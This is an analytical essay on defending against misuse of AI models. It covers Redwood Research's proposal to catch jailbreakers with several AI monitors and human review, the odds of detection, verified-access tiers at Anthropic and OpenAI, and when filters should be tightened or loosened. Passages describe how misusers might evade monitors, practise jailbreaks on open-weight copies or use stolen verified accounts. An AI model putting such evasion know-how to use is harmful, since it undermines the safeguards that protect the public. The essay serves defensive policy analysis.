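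Many different people have to do the adapting, and they may be slow. Companies already struggle to install the security fixes they receive. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warns that companies which can't handle the coming surge in fixes will end up with a giant backlog. Biology has similar delays. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would stop some people who have got good instructions from an assistant. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises research organisations to start assessing how a new policy on these checks will affect them before its procurement deadlines arrive. Until everyone complies, a misuser can look for a supplier that doesn't check.

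Bernardi and colleagues offer a way of finding options and don't claim that any of their examples would work well enough, so their paper is better evidence that restrictions erode than that adaptation can replace them. The two papers share an author, Anderljung, and their positions are closer than they look, because restrictions can delay the harm and society can use the delay to prepare.

### Redwood Research's alternative to a robust model

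A developer may also be able to control very dangerous misuse even if its model is easy to jailbreak. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, proposes a method that relies on catching the people who attempt it.

For biology, the developer would first remove the most dangerous subjects from the main model's training data. Users who need them would apply for a separate model, show a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several different AI monitors would check the conversations, and some would receive only the request or only the answer, so that one jailbreak is less likely to get past them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious queries. The developer would ban anyone they caught attempting a jailbreak, and would permanently ban anyone they caught attempting bioterrorism and refer them to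 the FBI.

The monitors can be poor because the misuser has to get past them so many times. If they notice each harmful query with probability $d$ and he needs $n$ queries, the chance of catching him before he finishes is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

In Redwood Research's example, experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and this catches just 5% of a competent misuser's queries. If he needs 100 of them, the chance of catching him is 99.4%. It falls quickly if he needs fewer queries or hides them better:

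| Queries needed | Chance of catching him at 5% per query | Chance of catching him at 1% per query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

Redwood Research assumes that making a weapon with an AI assistant's help takes at least hundreds of queries. It accepts that between one and 30 very good answers might be enough, and that its conclusions could depend on which is true.

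#### Is one missed case tolerable?

Even a 99.4% chance of catching each misuser may not be enough if many people try. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 6% with ten attempts and about 70% with 200. Redwood Research anticipates this objection and suggests that the developer shut down the biology model or greatly improve its monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open. If attempts are independent and experts read flagged queries promptly, the chance that somebody succeeds before the fourth investigation opens is only about 2%.

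That addresses the problem of numbers well, but it doesn't help if the first misuser gets through. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, a 0.6% chance of success means an average of about 600 deaths per attempt. In the fraud example, a scammer who goes unnoticed for an extra six days does another $60,000 of damage. One missed case is clearly tolerable for fraud, so a developer can reasonably rely on this kind of system there. A missed case involving a weapon that could cause a pandemic isn't tolerable if the developer can easily reduce the risk further.

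The calculation also assumes that each query gives the monitors a new chance to catch the misuser. Suppose one misuser in 20 can write in a way that always fools all the monitors. Then about 5% of misusers succeed, roughly eight times the original figure, however many queries they need. Redwood Research acknowledges that its approach fails against such a person, but hopes the threat of a ban will stop him from practising. He could still practise on a copy of the system built from downloadable models, so the proposal includes red teams that do this and then try to make about 50 varied bioterrorism queries without being caught.

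The threat of prosecution adds less protection than it seems to. It may deter someone who hopes to live an ordinary life afterwards, but not someone who expects to die in the attack or works for a foreign government.

Redwood Research expects cybercrime to be easier to control, because AI would mainly make hackers cheaper to employ. It suggests that to keep the damage below $100 million, the developer might only need to limit cybercrime queries to 100,000, which assumes $1,000 of damage per query. That assumption is outdated. In the espionage campaign GTG-1002, the model did most of the hacking itself, so a single session can now do far more than $1,000 of damage.

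The proposal therefore works best as a second layer behind a good filter for biological weapons, and as the main defence against misuse that takes many steps, each doing limited damage. Redwood Research itself says a more robust model would make the task notably easier.

### Verified access as a partial replacement for filters

Anthropic began with broad filters and has relaxed them for people whose identity and purpose it can check. The best argument for this order is that a filter can be too strict for a few months without lasting damage, while one that is too loose may allow something irreversible. But the researchers hindered by strict filters have no say in how long the restrictions last. Biologists got almost no help from Fable 5 when it launched in June 2026. When Anthropic announced new support for scientists, it still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models, except for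 the first participants in a new access programme. By mid-November, life scientists could apply for the successor model.

Verifying users can work because the same request is more likely to be harmful from some people than from others. Suppose a harmful exploit does 5,000 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good. The developer should then block any request with more than a 1 in 5,001 chance of being harmful. If one in 1,000 exploit requests from the public is harmful, but only one in 100,000 from verified security firms is, the developer should block the public's requests and allow the firms'.

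The verified accounts then become valuable to criminals. If stolen accounts and dishonest employees raise the figure to one in 4,000, the developer should block the verified firms too. Verification therefore needs to be combined with monitoring. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts banks' identity checks to biology, explains that identity checks alone can't detect gradual misuse, and that monitoring without verified identities can't show who is responsible. It proposes that institutions vouch for their researchers, whom they already vet through hiring, training and ethics reviews, and that the developer monitor what those researchers do.

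#### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic has let some users bypass its filters since at least 2025, when it described vetting them by hand for their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. In April 2026 it restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview. It decided against a general release because the model's abilities had increased so much, and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

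The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations that used the model to look for flaws in their own software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including healthcare, energy and communications companies, after they met its security requirements.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given security teams less restricted versions of weaker models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers of the new programme:

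| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic unlocks | What it still restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, infrastructure operators, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Simulated attacks |
| Red Team Access | Internal and government red teams, and security testing firms, but no individuals | Penetration tests and simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | Ransomware, physical damage and tests of high-risk safety systems |
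| Specialized Access | A few organisations with permission to test high-risk systems, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Least of the three, though the usage policy still applies |

Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multistep attacks, five times each. Without verification, the filters blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is practically the same as the 67.6% success rate without safeguards.

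The results are good evidence that the filters treat the three groups of users differently. They also mean that the filters offer almost no protection against attacks like these from someone who got Red Team Access dishonestly. In that case, Anthropic depends on vetting and monitoring, which the test didn't cover. The test also didn't measure how often Defense Access blocks the defensive work it is supposed to allow.

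The programme requires Anthropic to store customers' data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that Anthropic has temporarily exempted from data storage for Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1 can join without it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends this exception to eligible customers of the newer model. These customers therefore have weaker filters, and Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for misuse. They may well be the most trustworthy customers, but anyone who stole one of their accounts would benefit from both gaps.

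Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. The usual 30-day storage rule applies to the Mythos models. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a verified biologist who uses Mythos 5.2 instead of Fable 5.2 gets different safeguards but the same capability.

#### OpenAI's programmes

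OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that the company limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. A source list by AppSec Santa (2026) includes OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI sets clearer conditions for its biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company, after considering their biosafety and security controls. On the application form, OpenAI asks institutions to declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct, precautions such as background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for dealing with threats from their own staff. Approved uses include regulatory work and supervised teaching.

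The institution's own staff can notice things that OpenAI can't, such as a researcher asking about a pathogen that has nothing to do with his project. But ticking a box doesn't prove that anyone is watching. OpenAI could check, for instance, by arranging for a researcher to make suspicious requests and seeing whether the named person hears about them.

#### What verified access has produced

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The organisations also sorted their findings differently, so the totals are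 rough.

Even if the number were much smaller, a filter that blocked everyone would have had a large downside. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the owner fixes it, and Anthropic doesn't say alongside these totals how many were fixed. Anthropic also acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the patch at greater risk.

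### Open-weight models and the time that filters buy

A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, gives up verified access, filters, bans and monitoring. Redwood Research says its proposal doesn't help at all with such models. The developer's main decisions come before publication, when it chooses which subjects to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the model at all. Redwood Research would hold back a model that makes biological weapons substantially easier to build until society has strong enough defences or the other steps are difficult enough.

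However, other developers may not hold back when one does. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and could release those models without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic sells access to Mythos and has reasons to stress its lead, so the estimate is only a rough guide. But if it is right, filters on the most advanced closed models mostly delay misuse of a new ability by less than a year.

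The value of the delay that filters provide depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time. Suppose they have 33,000 serious flaws to fix and fix 1,000 a month. They would fix 6,000 if the filters held for six months and 12,000 if they held for a year. If they fixed 3,000 a month, they would fix 18,000 in the first six months. These rates are invented, but a developer in this position should probably spend its next dollar on helping people install fixes rather than on making its filter slightly stronger.

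A six-month delay helps less against biological weapons than against software exploits. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while vaccines, protective equipment and checks on DNA orders take much longer to put in place. The delay is therefore a stronger reason to use filters against exploits than to rely on filters alone against biological weapons. However, making a biological weapon also requires materials and practical skill, which a downloaded model can't provide.

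Filters are still useful even though open-weight models will catch up with today's closed models, because by then the closed models will probably have new abilities that nobody else offers. A developer should keep its strictest filters on those new abilities and relax the filters on abilities that have become widely available.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can differ between fields. An open-weight model might match a closed one at programming but remain far behind in virology, perhaps because its developer left virology out of the training data. A developer estimating the lag should therefore test rival models on the specific dangerous task rather than rely on average scores across general benchmarks.

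### Signs of a wrong balance

A developer can notice that it has divided its effort badly without estimating the total harm. One sign is that false positives keep rising while misuse doesn't fall. The filter is then probably blocking more harmless requests while misusers get around it. Widening the safety margin further won't help, and the money would do more good in monitoring or verified access. Before moving the money, the developer has to check that misuse hasn't fallen, because better monitoring can find more cases even when there is less misuse. It can check by planting a known number of test campaigns and measuring what share of them its monitoring detects.

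Repeat offenders are another sign that a developer needs more prevention. If 60 of every 100 accounts it bans belong to people it has banned before, its bans mostly inconvenience people rather than stop them. It needs stronger identity checks or, if those are impossible, stronger filters. A low share of repeat offenders is reassuring only if the developer is good at linking accounts that belong to the same person, and OpenAI missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

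A developer may also patch jailbreaks more slowly than people find them. If outsiders report five a week and the developer fixes three, 20 are still open after ten weeks. Hiring more people to write patches may help, but the backlog usually suggests that the developer is fixing individual prompts when it should be blocking whole types of jailbreak. Jailbreaks that only produce rude jokes can wait for a patch, but if the open ones are severe, the developer should restrict the affected subject until it catches up.

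The most worrying sign is a developer loosening its filters because it trusts monitoring it hasn't tested. Users notice the drop in false positives immediately, but the extra misuse may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber filters produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because the model is now allowed to find software flaws for anyone. Allowing this may well be right, but the figure doesn't show whether monitoring catches people who use those flaws in an attack.

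Before loosening a filter, a developer should work out how much faster it must respond to misuse. Suppose a misuser can get two harmful answers a day and the team bans him within seven days, so he gets at most 14. If the looser filter lets him get four a day, the team has to ban him within three and a half days to keep him to the same total. To know whether its team is fast enough, the developer needs to have measured how long its bans take.
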